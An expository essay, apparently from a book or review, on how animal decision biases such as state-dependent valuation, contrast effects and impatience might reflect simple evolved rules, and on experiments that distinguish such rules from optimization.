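In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings to peck at one signal for food when they were hungry and at another when they had recently eaten. The second signal always brought food after 10 seconds. The first took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. When the birds could choose, they preferred the signal they had learned while hungry, even when it meant a longer wait, though the length of the extra wait affected their choices. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) report in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* that hunger at the time of the choice made no difference.

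*Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes an experiment in which locusts ate peppermint-flavored grass when hungry and lemon-flavored grass when less hungry. They later preferred peppermint, and reversing the treatments reversed the preference. Kacelnik's group calls this state-dependent valuation learning, and thinks it works well in nature, where food usually benefits an animal more when it is hungry.

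In 2012 John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston built a model to explain how the bias could evolve. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, describe it in detail. An animal has to survive a winter of 500 time steps. It stores up to 10 units of energy, uses one per step and dies if it runs out. In good conditions, a risky food source provides 1.8 units per step on average and a safe source 1.4. In sparse conditions, the averages are 0.8 and 1.2. Conditions switch with probability 0.02 per step, and the animal can't observe them directly. It often has access to only one source, but when it has both, it picks the one with the higher remembered value, *V*. After getting *u* units from a source, it updates that source's value to

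*V_new = 0.98 V_old + 0.02 u e^(k(r − 5))*,

where *r* is its current energy reserve. If *k* is zero, the animal values food the same whatever its reserves. The animals survived best when *k* was −0.2, which makes one unit count as 1.8 when reserves are at 2 and as 0.55 when they are at 8. Low reserves usually mean that conditions are sparse, and the bias steers the animal toward the source that is better then.

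Halpern and Seeman found that simpler rules do better in the same model. One always takes the safe source when it is available. Another has two internal states and switches to the risky source after getting two units there, and to the safe source after getting nothing from the risky one. The table compares these rules with an imaginary animal that always knows the conditions. In the harsher settings, the safe source barely covers the animal's needs and the risky one is worse in sparse conditions, but the animal can usually choose between them.

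| Rule | Survival, original settings | Survival, harsher settings |
|---|---|---|
| Always knows the conditions | 91% | 86% |
| Always takes the safe source | almost 91% | 70% |
| Two internal states | over 85% | 74% |
| State-dependent values | just under 80% | 5% |

The animal with state-dependent values does worse because its values change slowly. When conditions turn sparse after a long good spell, it keeps choosing the risky source for a while.

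The original model therefore shows that the bias benefits an animal that already learns values in this way, but it does not explain why selection would favor this kind of learning over simpler rules. One possible reason is that the simpler rules require the animal to know which source is safe, while the learner discovers which source is worth more. Halpern and Seeman answer that an animal could identify the safe source from a short record of recent payoffs. They also report that, according to Kacelnik, the preference fades once animals have experienced both sources in the same state, so the bias may do a wild animal little harm.

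### Contrast effects

In the 1940s Leo Crespi trained rats to run down a passage for food. Rats used to large rewards ran more slowly for a small one than rats that had only ever received the small one, which is called a negative contrast effect. In a positive contrast effect, animals work harder for a good reward if they are used to a poor one.

McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Houston published a model of both effects in 2013, which the University of Bristol summarized in *Why animals compare the present with the past* (2013). The animal in the model doesn't know how conditions tend to change. If it is used to plenty, it treats a bad day as temporary and rests until things improve. If it is used to scarcity, it expects scarcity to continue and can't risk resting.

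Suppose a habitat can be rich or poor. In a rich habitat, a bad day has a 50 percent chance of being followed by a good day, and a good day has a 10 percent chance of being followed by a bad one. In a poor habitat, these figures are reversed. Two animals, each equally likely at first to be in either habitat, both have a bad day today. The first had ten good days before it, so it is almost certainly in a rich habitat and has about a 50 percent chance of a good day tomorrow. The second had ten bad days before it, so it is almost certainly in a poor habitat and has about a 10 percent chance. The two animals should therefore act differently today, although their present conditions are identical. In Crespi's experiment, the rats' earlier rewards did not predict whether large rewards would return, so letting those earlier rewards affect their behavior looked like a mistake.

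### Preferences that depend on the other options

Economists usually expect a rational chooser's preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also expect regularity, meaning that adding a third option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Organisms from slime molds to honeybees sometimes violate one of these principles. Lone ants, for example, changed their choice between two nests when researchers added a decoy.

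Some apparently irrational choices come from changes in the animal's condition. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik traced such choices by starlings to differences in the birds' energy reserves. Other effects of context arise while the animal is learning. Kacelnik and colleagues describe starlings that met food signals one at a time in two settings. The signals meant a delay of 5 or 10 seconds in the first setting, and 10 or 20 seconds in the second. When the birds later chose between the two 10-second signals, they preferred the one from the second setting, which had been the better of its pair.

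Even an animal that chooses optimally can violate regularity if the options it sees today will still be there tomorrow. *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* (Trimmer, 2013) showed this with models in which the best choice depends on the animal's state. As an invented example, suppose an animal has one portion of food in reserve, uses one a day and needs to have one left after two days. It can forage in three places.

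| Place | Food found per day | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | One portion, 80% of the time | 0% |
| B | One portion, always | 5% |
| C | Two portions, always | 20% |

If only A and B are available, the animal should go to B on both days, which gives it a 90 percent chance of success. Starting at A would give it a 76 percent chance, because if it found nothing on the first day it could not make up the shortage. If C is also available, the animal should start at A, then go to B the next day if it found food and to C if it didn't. This gives it a 92 percent chance of success. Adding C makes A the best first choice, although the animal would not choose C on the first day.

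This explanation holds only if the options persist. In most decoy experiments, the options on one trial don't predict those on the next, so an animal that acts as if they do will seem irrational. Similar models can produce intransitive choices, because each pair of options protects the animal differently against future hunger.

### The hot-hand belief

Many basketball fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score on the next shot. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no such tendency in players' records, and the belief became known as the hot-hand fallacy. Fawcett and colleagues attribute it to a general rule of expecting successes to cluster, as fruit and prey often do. They report that experiments with computerized foraging and gambling tasks largely support this view.

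If each outcome has an 80 percent chance of being repeated, someone who always guesses that the last outcome will recur is right 80 percent of the time. With a fair coin, the same person is right half the time, like everybody else, so the habit does no harm. The habit reduces accuracy when outcomes are independent but not equally likely. In the guessing experiments with two lights, copying the last outcome reduces accuracy as much as probability matching does.

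The basketball evidence no longer clearly shows a fallacy. In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo pointed out a bias in how researchers had measured streaks. If many people each toss a fair coin three times and calculate the share of tosses right after a head that are also heads, their answers average 5/12, not 1/2. A player who scores equally often after hits and after misses in a short record is therefore probably doing better after hits than chance predicts. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias, they found evidence of streaks in the 1985 data. Fans may still exaggerate the effect, but their belief may be partly correct.

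### Impatient jays

In a standard self-control test, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later, then waits for the next trial. Animals often take the small reward even when it gets them less food overall. In 2001 Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays this test and a patch-leaving task with the same payoffs. They argued that a short-term rule, which considers only the time until the next food, does badly in the self-control test but well in the patch-leaving task.

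Suppose a jay chooses between 2 pellets after 5 seconds and 4 pellets after 15 seconds, with a 30-second wait before each trial. If it ignores the wait, it compares 2/5 with 4/15 pellets per second and takes the small reward. But with the wait included, the small reward brings 2 pellets every 35 seconds and the large one brings 4 every 45, so the jay would get more food by choosing the large one.

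In the patch version, the jay travels for 30 seconds and gets 2 pellets after another 5 seconds. It can then stay 10 more seconds for 2 more pellets or leave for a new patch. The short-term rule now compares 2/10 with 2/35, because the next food after leaving is 35 seconds away, and the jay stays. Staying is also the better choice over the long term. In general, if the smaller total is *A₁* at time *t₁*, the larger is *A₂* at time *t₂*, and travel takes *T*, the short-term rule stays when

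*(A₂ − A₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > A₁/(T + t₁)*,

which is algebraically the same condition as

*A₂/(T + t₂) > A₁/(T + t₁)*.

The short-term rule therefore maximizes the long-term rate in this patch, although the jay never calculates that rate. Wild jays probably decide whether to stay with a food source far more often than they choose between two delayed rewards. Like melioration, the rule reduces total returns only where local returns predict them poorly.

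### Testing the explanation

Researchers can usually imagine an environment in which a given bias would be useful. Fawcett and colleagues recognize this problem and note that finding one adaptive explanation doesn't rule out others. The bias may do too little harm for selection to remove it, or the nervous system may be unable to do better. The theory can also explain opposite biases. Fawcett and colleagues describe how selection can favor pessimism when offspring seldom leave their birthplace, and optimism when offspring disperse widely and good conditions last for generations. Either bias could therefore support the theory unless researchers independently measure dispersal and how long conditions last.

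This explanation can be tested. If it is correct, many biases should be strongest in species from strongly fluctuating environments, so animals that specialize in fruit or nectar should show some of them more than grazers do. Researchers could also expose groups of animals to different rates of change, or let fruit flies evolve under different rates, and see whether their biases differ.

The comparative evidence on contrast effects doesn't clearly support the first prediction. Experimenters have found negative contrast in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and many mammals, but not in goldfish, turtles or pigeons. The bees feed on nectar, as the prediction requires, but the mammals include sheep and fallow deer, which graze. These findings don't refute the prediction, because it concerns the strength of the effect and the studies mostly establish whether it occurs. *Mechanisms Underlying Absolute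 and Relative Reward Value in Vertebrates* (2022) emphasizes that negative contrast occurs in mammals but not goldfish, a pattern that could also reflect common ancestry.

The list of species is not very reliable either. Toads were listed as lacking the effect until Muzio, Yohena and Papini (2022) reported it in *Evidence of successive negative contrast in terrestrial toads (Rhinella arenarum)*. A study of 13 dogs had found signs of it, but Riemer, Ellis and colleagues (2016), in *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs*, found none when they closely followed its method with 45 dogs. Positive contrast, which the model also predicts, is harder to detect. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* (2019) lists reasons experiments might miss it, such as animals already working as fast as they can.

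*Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk* (2026) notes that in newer studies chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and capuchins range from risk-seeking to risk-averse depending on the task. These results complicate an earlier pattern in which primates' attitudes to risk seemed to follow their diets. Chimpanzees, which depend on variable foods, tended to gamble on uncertain rewards, while bonobos, whose food is more stable, avoided them. State-dependent valuation, by contrast, appears in starlings, pigeons, fish and locusts alike, so researchers can't use its presence or absence to compare habitats, though they could compare its strength.

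### What counts as an error

Psychologists have had a related dispute about people. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics-and-biases school, which studies heuristics through the errors they cause. In one experiment, they told some people that a group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. They then described a man from the group without hinting at his profession. In both cases, the median answer was a 50 percent chance that he was an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how well a description fits a stereotype and ignore how common each profession is.

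In 1978, researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School to estimate the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one will test positive, so the chance is about 2 percent. Only 18 percent of those asked came close, and 45 percent answered 95 percent.

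Gigerenzer and others in the ecological-rationality school replied that people evolved to learn from counts of events, not from percentages. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby restated the medical problem in counts, 76 percent of participants answered correctly. Gigerenzer also argued that, on a frequentist view, a probability describes how often something happens in a long series, so a judgment about one man's profession can't violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 that some of the errors also occur when people judge frequencies.

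Samuels, Stich and Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that the heuristics-and-biases school and its opponents agree on more than they admit. The school claims that people regularly make certain errors and that heuristics explain many of them. It sometimes seems to claim that people have no better tools, but Kahneman and Tversky said explicitly that people may use other procedures too. The opponents claim that people reason well when information comes in a suitable form, which is compatible with the finding that they reason badly when it doesn't. Looking for formats that remove errors would also make little sense if people made none.

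This argument is convincing about the experimental results, but one school judges whether a single answer follows the rules of probability, while the other judges how well a rule performs across an environment. A rat that slows down for a small reward can be wrong by the first standard and right by the second. The first standard matters more when a doctor explains a positive test to a patient. If she says the chance of disease is 95 percent when it is 2 percent, the patient may have unnecessary treatment, however well the doctor's way of judging worked for her ancestors. But the second approach suggests a remedy for the doctor's error, giving her the test's results as counts.

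## Experiments that separate a simple rule from internal optimization

When we explain a bias by a rule that suits some other environment, we assume that the animal follows a rule. A rat that slows down when its rewards shrink could be following a rule, or it could be comparing what it expects from running with what it expects from waiting. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which they predict different behavior.

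### The identification problem

If a simple rule and an optimizer would choose the same action in every situation a researcher has observed, the researcher cannot tell from those observations which one produced the behavior, however many there are. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Researchers can solve it only by observing situations in which the rule and the optimizer would act differently.

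Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists*, point out that "optimize" can mean behaving in the best way or searching for the best way. A search that improves a solution in small steps may stop at one that is better than similar solutions but much worse than the best available, so an animal that optimizes internally may still behave badly. Because a rule of thumb can also produce perfect behavior, how well an animal behaves does not show which process it is using.

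Two simple rules can also be hard to tell apart. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe two that a bee could use to choose between two species of flower. Under a sampling rule, the bee stays with one species, occasionally tries the other, and switches if the trial yields more nectar than its recent average. Under a failures rule, it switches after a fixed number of empty flowers in a row. Either rule can make a lone bee obey the matching law and distributes competing bees so that none could do better by moving. Telling the rules apart therefore requires the order of visits as well as the number, because a bee using the failures rule never switches just after finding nectar, while a bee using the sampling rule sometimes does.

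### Fighting over a burrow

One way to tell a simple rule from internal optimization is to find cases where a cue doesn't match what it usually indicates. The great golden digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, stocks a burrow with paralyzed katydids, relatives of crickets, and lays a single egg there. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow. When they meet, they usually fight until one flees, and the winner keeps everything both have caught. Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) analyzed such fights in *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, using records of 68 marked females from three sites over six seasons.

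Coleman and Gross (1992) give the example of two wasps fighting over a burrow that holds five katydids, two brought by one wasp and three by the other. The winner gets all five. If each wasp fought for as long as the contents justified, either would be equally likely to give up first. If each fought in proportion to her own catch, the wasp that brought two should give up first. She should give up just as soon in a burrow that holds ten katydids if she brought only two.

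The wasps seemed to fight in proportion to their own catch. Economists call this the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that governments kept funding partly because they had already spent so much on it. The fights are evidence against the idea that a wasp both knows what the burrow contains and compares the future benefits of staying and leaving. But they don't show that the wasp follows a rule such as "fight in proportion to your own work".

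Dawkins suggests in *Constraints on Perfection* that the wasps can't count the katydids in the burrow. A wasp that has brought four knows there are at least four, so she should expect a larger total than a wasp that has brought two, and fight longer. Alan Grafen calculated the stable strategy for wasps with only this information, and the fights it predicts look much like the real ones. *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström, 1982) also disputes that the wasps commit the fallacy. The wasps could therefore be following a simple rule or calculating from limited information.

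Dawkins acknowledges that adding a constraint after seeing the data would be suspect in a test of whether animals optimize at all. He defends the constraint as a hypothesis about what this species can sense, and cites separate evidence from the same population that the wasps can't assess a burrow's contents.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because a wasp's own catch is part of the total, so the two tend to rise together, and a good hunter may also be a strong fighter. G. P. Baerends avoided these problems in 1941 by changing the contents of burrows himself. He studied another digger wasp, *Ammophila campestris*, which feeds two or three larvae of different ages in separate burrows. Each morning the female inspects every burrow. When Baerends changed a burrow's contents before this inspection, she adjusted the amount of food she brought there for the whole day.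 When he changed them later, she did not adjust the amount, even though she kept bringing food to the burrow.

This wasp responds to a burrow's contents, but only as she finds them on one inspection a day. Dawkins infers that assessing a burrow uses up resources, if only time. *Sphex* stocks one burrow at a time and seldom has to share it, so the benefit of being able to count katydids might not justify the resources it requires.

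### Making a reward worthless

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may have learned only to press when it sees the lever, or it may press because it expects pellets and wants them. Both explanations predict the same behavior while the pellets are worth having, so an experimenter has to change their value to the rat to tell which is right.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the earned food, and others averse to the free food, by following it with an injection that made them ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

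The test works because it withholds the food. Suppose a rat stores only a strength for pressing, which moves a tenth of the way toward the value of each outcome. If each press brought pellets that now disgusted the rat, the strength would fall below half its starting value after seven presses, and the rat would soon stop without representing the pellets in advance. When no food arrives, the strength falls at the same rate whichever food the rat has come to dislike. A difference between the groups must therefore come from what the rats remember about the food that pressing used to bring. Using a second food meant that both groups had been ill and had an aversion, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

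Other experimenters have extended the design to choices between actions. They trained thirsty rats to make several responses, each of which earned a drink with a different flavor, then paired one flavor with illness or sugar. In a test without drinks, the rats made the response for that flavor less often if it had been paired with illness and more often if it had been paired with sugar.

These results come close to showing internal optimization, since the rat represents several options and their outcomes, and its preferences change when the values of those outcomes change. But they don't show how the rat combines what it remembers. It might compare the options, or each option might produce a tendency to act that depends on the remembered value of its outcome.

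The values themselves may also come from a simple procedure. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they were hungry and tested them when they were not. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the food while they weren't hungry. An animal that calculated the food's value from its current hunger would not need that experience. The rats relied on a value learned in an earlier state, as did the starlings that overvalued food they had first encountered when hungry.

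Long training can also change the result. In a 1982 study, Adams found that an aversion to the reward reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500. An animal can therefore act on the expected outcome early in training and press out of habit later, so a single test identifies the mechanism only for that stage of training.

Brain damage can also impair an animal's ability to recall what an action's outcome is worth without impairing its ability to learn the action. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to the area of the cortex that processes taste learned normally to press levers and pull chains for food. After eating their fill of one food, these rats reduced their responses for it less than healthy rats did, but only when the test provided no food. This suggests that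 they noticed the food's lower value when they tasted it but had trouble remembering it otherwise.

### Where the next cell goes

Detailed predictions can separate explanations that make the same general prediction. Economizing on material would make a paper wasp's nest compact, but so would the building rule described earlier, which puts each new cell where the combined age of the adjoining walls is greatest. The two explanations differ in their predictions for the first six cells.

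The cells are numbered in the order the wasp builds them. The rule puts cell 3 in a notch between cells 1 and 2, cell 4 in the notch on the opposite side, and cell 5 against cells 1 and 3. If the wasp adds one cell a day, the walls of the first five cells are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 days old when she starts the sixth. Five of the open sites for that cell touch two existing cells each.

| Cells the site touches | Combined age of walls | Shape of the nest with six cells |
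|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 7 days | One cell with five around it |
| 2 and 3 | 7 days | Triangle |
| 1 and 5 | 6 days | One cell with five around it |
| 2 and 4 | 6 days | Parallelogram |
| 3 and 5 | 4 days | Parallelogram |

A cell at any of these sites shares two existing walls and needs four new ones, so minimizing material would allow all three shapes. But the rule never produces the parallelogram, whatever the pace of building, because the combined age of cells 2 and 3 is always greater than that of cells 2 and 4 or cells 3 and 5.

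Differences like this one add up as the nest grows, so 155 arrangements are consistent with economy of material, although observers have found only 18. An optimizer that accounted for something besides material, such as strength, might also produce those 18, but someone would have to identify that factor and show that it excludes the other arrangements.

Nests with more than 15 cells take forms that the rule doesn't predict. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer suggest that the wasp may no longer visit every possible site, or that she may find it harder to judge small differences in the walls' ages as the nest gets older. They also suggest that she could judge a wall's age by the scent deposited on it during building or by the condition of the larva inside. An experimenter could test whether she uses scent by altering it on one wall and seeing whether she builds the next cell in a different place.

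Behavior is not always detailed enough to identify the rule behind it. The flight paths of hunting dragonflies, for example, fit several steering rules about equally well. When choices don't identify the rule, response times can help. Someone asked whether 71 or 48 is larger could decide by the first digits alone, much as take-the-best decides by a single cue. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that the second digits affect how long people take even when the first digits differ, which rules out the simplest version of that procedure. For decisions with several cues, researchers can also record which cues a person looks up.

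### Preferences that change gradually

Small departures from an optimum can be informative because each mechanism should cause its own kind of error. Consider a great tit that finds large and small worms one after another. A large worm provides 2 units of energy and a small one 1 unit, and the bird needs 5 seconds to eat either. If it searches for an average of *s* seconds between large worms and eats nothing else, it gains

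*2 / (s + 5)*

units per second. While it is eating a small worm, it gains 1/5 of a unit per second. It should therefore ignore small worms when *s* is less than 5 and eat every one it finds when *s* is more than 5. How common the small worms are makes no difference.

In 1977 John Krebs and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with great tits. The birds became more selective as large prey became more common, but they changed gradually, while the model predicts a sudden switch. Biologists call this a partial preference.

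Errors in judging the search time *s* could produce it. The table shows what would happen if the bird's estimates were correct on average but had a standard deviation of 1 second.

| True search time between large worms | Small worms eaten, exact optimizer | Small worms eaten, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | none | 2% |
| 4 s | none | 16% |
| 6 s | all | 84% |
| 7 s | all | 98% |

These mistakes reduce energy intake only slightly. With 4 seconds between large worms and 5 seconds of search between small ones, even a bird that ate every small worm would gain only about 3 percent less energy than one that ate none.

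Hutchinson and Gigerenzer mention two other possible causes. The birds may mistake one kind of prey for the other, and mistaking small worms for large ones would lead them to eat some small worms even when large ones were very common. Or the way they learn how common prey are may make them sensitive to runs of bad luck, so that they would be more likely to eat a small worm just after an unusually long wait for a large one. Researchers also have to check each bird separately, because averaging several birds with sharp thresholds in different places would produce a gradual curve.

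More than one mechanism can explain the same error, as with the homing errors of desert ants. Partial preferences are more helpful because the order of a bird's choices contains evidence about the mechanism that the overall percentages leave out.

### Choosing a mate

Rejecting a simple rule does not establish optimization, as research on mate choice shows. In 1980 Anthony Janetos described several ways a female might choose among males she visits one at a time, including the two rules mentioned earlier, a fixed threshold and the best of a fixed number, *N*. Janetos argued that animals follow rules that perform well without being optimal. Leslie Real accepted that limited information restricts females to simple rules, but expected natural selection to have set the threshold or *N* at the best value for the environment.

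Suppose that the quality of males is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A female who inspects five males and takes the best gets an average quality of 0.83. A female who takes the first male above 0.67 gets the same average after an average of only three visits. Their movements would therefore distinguish the two rules even though the average quality of their mates would not. The best of five males is the last one only a fifth of the time, so the first female returns to an earlier male in 80 percent of searches, while the second never returns to one.

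Neither rule produces the number of returns that observers typically see, but a slightly richer rule could produce a number in between. Suppose a female uses the threshold of 0.67 but returns to the best male she has seen if none of the first five exceeds it. She will find no male above the threshold in 13 percent of her searches and will go back to an earlier male in about 11 percent.

An optimality model can also predict that a female will return to males she has already visited. In 1996, Barney Luttbeg calculated how a female should divide her attention when one visit gives an imperfect impression of a male, and found that she should concentrate further visits on the males that looked most promising. Repeated visits to a few males would therefore fit both an optimizer with imperfect information and a fixed rule of returning to the best male so far. An experimenter could separate the two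 by changing how much a visit reveals about a male, which should change how often an optimizer returns but not how often a female following the fixed rule does.

### Fitting models to single choices

Researchers can also compare models by how well they predict each choice. In 1978 John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits two feeding places that gave food with different probabilities, which the birds had to learn. A bird that settles too soon may choose the worse place, and one that samples too long wastes visits on it. The birds stopped sampling close to the best time the researchers had calculated, and sampled for longer when the two probabilities were closer.

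A simple rule produces the same pattern without the bird estimating probabilities or thinking about the future. Suppose the bird alternates between the two places until one has rewarded it three more times than the other, then stays there. If the places reward 50 and 0 percent of visits, it samples for 12 visits on average. At 40 and 10 percent it samples for about 20, and at 30 and 20 percent for about 40.

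Varying the session length could distinguish this rule from an optimizer. With payoffs of 30 and 20 percent, waiting for a lead of three rewards picks the worse place 17 percent of the time. Waiting for a lead of four reduces this to 10 percent but takes about 12 more visits to the worse place, which loses about 1.2 rewards. Making fewer mistakes gains about 0.3 rewards if the bird has 50 visits left and 3.1 if it has 500. An optimizer should therefore sample longer when it expects a long session, while a bird that always waits for a lead of three should not.

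When models predict mostly the same choices, a better fit may be weak evidence for a model, particularly if that model is more flexible. A model recovery test checks whether fitting can tell the models apart. The researcher simulates animals that follow each model, fits every model to the simulated choices, and counts how often the fitting identifies the model that generated them.

Suppose the fitting identifies simulated optimizers 90 percent of the time, but also labels 30 percent of simulated rule followers as optimizers. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a real bird that the fitting labels an optimizer has only a 75 percent chance of being one. If the fitting mislabeled only 5 percent of rule followers, the chance would be about 95 percent. The simulation can't show whether the right model was left out of the comparison, which was also the weakness of the mouse study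 of patch leaving.

In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar addressed this weakness by not specifying the strategy in advance. They trained very small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one trial to the next, to predict the choices of individual animals and people. In six reward-learning tasks, networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than standard models and as well as much larger networks. A network with one unit stores a single number, and plotting how that number changes after each outcome can show, for example, whether a reward has the same effect on an animal that already favors an option as on one that doesn't.

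Training a network on an animal's choices makes researchers less likely to find only the strategies they thought of, but it can't distinguish an optimizer from a simple rule if both would have made the same choices in the task the animal faced. The network could still suggest a strategy for experimenters to test by changing the value of an outcome or the length of a session.

### The wasp that repeated herself

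Digger wasps also feature in a famous story about rigid behavior. A female brings a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects inside, then comes out and drags it in. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge wrote that if someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. He reported that this once happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that only seems intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether people might be sphexish in less obvious ways.

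Keijzer (2013) traced the history of the story that a digger wasp will endlessly repeat its burrow inspection if an experimenter keeps moving its cricket. The story goes back to observations that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879. The experiments have always had mixed results. Fabre himself found that some wasps gave up the inspection after a few repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Later writers in philosophy and cognitive science described the endless repetition and mostly left out the exceptions.

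Even forty repetitions would show only that moving the cricket makes this wasp inspect again. An optimizer might do the same, because a moved cricket could mean that something has disturbed the site. If an inspection takes 10 seconds and a stocked burrow takes 10 hours of work, inspecting again is worthwhile when it saves the burrow more than once in 3,600 times. To test whether the wasp is rigid, an experimenter would have to change what she finds inside, for example by partly blocking the burrow, and see whether she behaves differently when she comes out.

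## When selection favors flexible optimization over fixed rules

A digger wasp that inspects her burrow again whenever her cricket has been moved needs very little machinery. A wasp that worked out whether each inspection was worth the time would need more, and she would do better only if inspecting were sometimes worth the time and sometimes not. Natural selection should favor the more flexible wasp if her better choices increase her reproduction by more than the extra machinery reduces it.

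### What flexibility costs

Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found other drawbacks to learning and memory in fruit flies. In 2003 they reported that larvae from flies bred for learning ability competed less well for scarce food. In 2005 they reported that flies forming long-term memories died sooner without food and water.

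Learning also takes time and causes mistakes. An animal that has to learn which berries make it ill will eat some of them, while one with an inborn aversion won't. A learner can also mistake chance events for patterns, much as a regression with many weights can fit chance variation in a small sample. A fixed rule avoids these problems but can fail when conditions change.

Eliassen (2009) used a model to compare foragers that learn about food patches with foragers that follow inherited rules for when to leave a patch and foragers that know everything about their environment. Learning was most efficient where finds gave reliable estimates of patch quality and conditions varied little. But it was most valuable where conditions varied over time and between patches, because a forager there gains more by telling good patches from bad ones.

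### Change within a lifetime and between generations

In 1991 David Stephens found that selection favors learning when the environment varies between generations but is stable within a lifetime. Biologists often describe learning as an adaptation to change, but if conditions change too fast, what an animal learns today won't help it tomorrow.

Suppose an animal eats one berry a day for 100 days. Each day either red or blue berries are worth 1 unit, and the other color is worth nothing. One kind of animal always eats red berries. Another kind, the learner, picks a color at random on the first day and after that eats whichever color was nourishing the day before. The ability to learn lowers its lifetime total by 5 units. The table gives the average lifetime totals.

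| Nourishing color | Always eats red | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Red, in every generation | 100 | 94.5 |
| One color for a whole lifetime, chosen at random in each generation | 50 | 94.5 |
| Red on a random 80 percent of days, in every generation | 80 | 63 |
| Chosen at random every day | 50 | 45 |

The learner does better only when the nourishing color stays the same for a lifetime but varies between generations. The fixed rule's average of 50 in this case is misleading, because it gets 100 in half of the generations and nothing in the others, and a single generation without food would end the lineage. Even if red were the nourishing color in most generations, the learner would have the higher average as long as red was nourishing in fewer than 94.5 percent of them.

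When red is nourishing on a random 80 percent of days, a learner that remembered many days would settle on red and do better than one that goes by yesterday alone. It still couldn't beat the fixed rule, which eats red from the start and uses no resources to learn.

The learner in this example stores one color and copies it. This rule of thumb makes its behavior flexible without internal optimization.

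### Evolving flies under controlled change

These ideas are difficult to test by comparing species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that researchers would have to assume things about the species' past that they often can't know. They add that "change" means different things in different models.

In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) avoided the first problem by controlling the change themselves. Their model compares how consistently one action is best across generations with how reliably an animal's experience indicates the best action. If one egg-laying site is best in 60 percent of generations and a fly's experience identifies the best site 90 percent of the time, flies should learn. If the percentages are reversed, they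 should rely on an inborn preference.

The researchers set these two quantities for populations of fruit flies choosing where to lay eggs and let the flies evolve for 30 generations. Some patterns of change favored learning and others selected against it, as the model implies. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of species, because the researchers imposed the differences in the populations' histories.

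Evolution can also make learning more selective. The review *Origins of Knowledge* describes a later experiment in which Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a color or an odor for dozens of generations of flies. How well the flies learned each association came to depend on how reliable it had been in their ancestors' environment.

Learning and inborn preferences also affect each other's evolution. Flies that learn to choose the right site can reproduce despite a poor inborn preference, which weakens selection against that preference. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila*, found that learning slowed the evolution of an inborn preference in some cases and sped it up in others.

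### A rule that pays for its own precision

Researchers can also simulate evolution and let it determine how complex a rule becomes. Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015), in *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, did this for a small bird that must survive 2,000 time steps of winter. The bird uses 1 unit of energy per step. Each step it forages, it has some chance of finding 4 units. This chance stays the same throughout the bird's life but varies between 25 and 75 percent from one generation to the next. Foraging exposes the bird to predators, especially if it is fat.

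A bird's best policy is to forage when its reserves are below a threshold and rest when they are above it. The threshold should be high where food is scarce and low where it is plentiful. Each simulated bird had 20 genes, each of which could set the threshold for a narrow range of food supply. If a gene was inactive, the bird used the threshold for the nearest poorer range with an active gene. Each active gene slightly raised the bird's metabolism.

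After a million generations, birds whose active genes didn't raise their metabolism kept about 12 of 20 genes active. The rest made so little difference that selection didn't maintain them. When having all 20 active would have raised metabolism by 5 percent, the birds kept about four. When it would have raised metabolism by 50 percent, they kept one or two.

Birds with four active genes survived almost as well as birds following the exact optimum, except where food was very scarce. Most of their active genes covered poor conditions, where mistakes are more dangerous. In rich conditions, the birds stored far more fat than they needed, which did little harm because being too fat is less risky than being too thin. The researchers suggest that a similarly crude mechanism might contribute to human obesity, though the model contains nothing specific to people.

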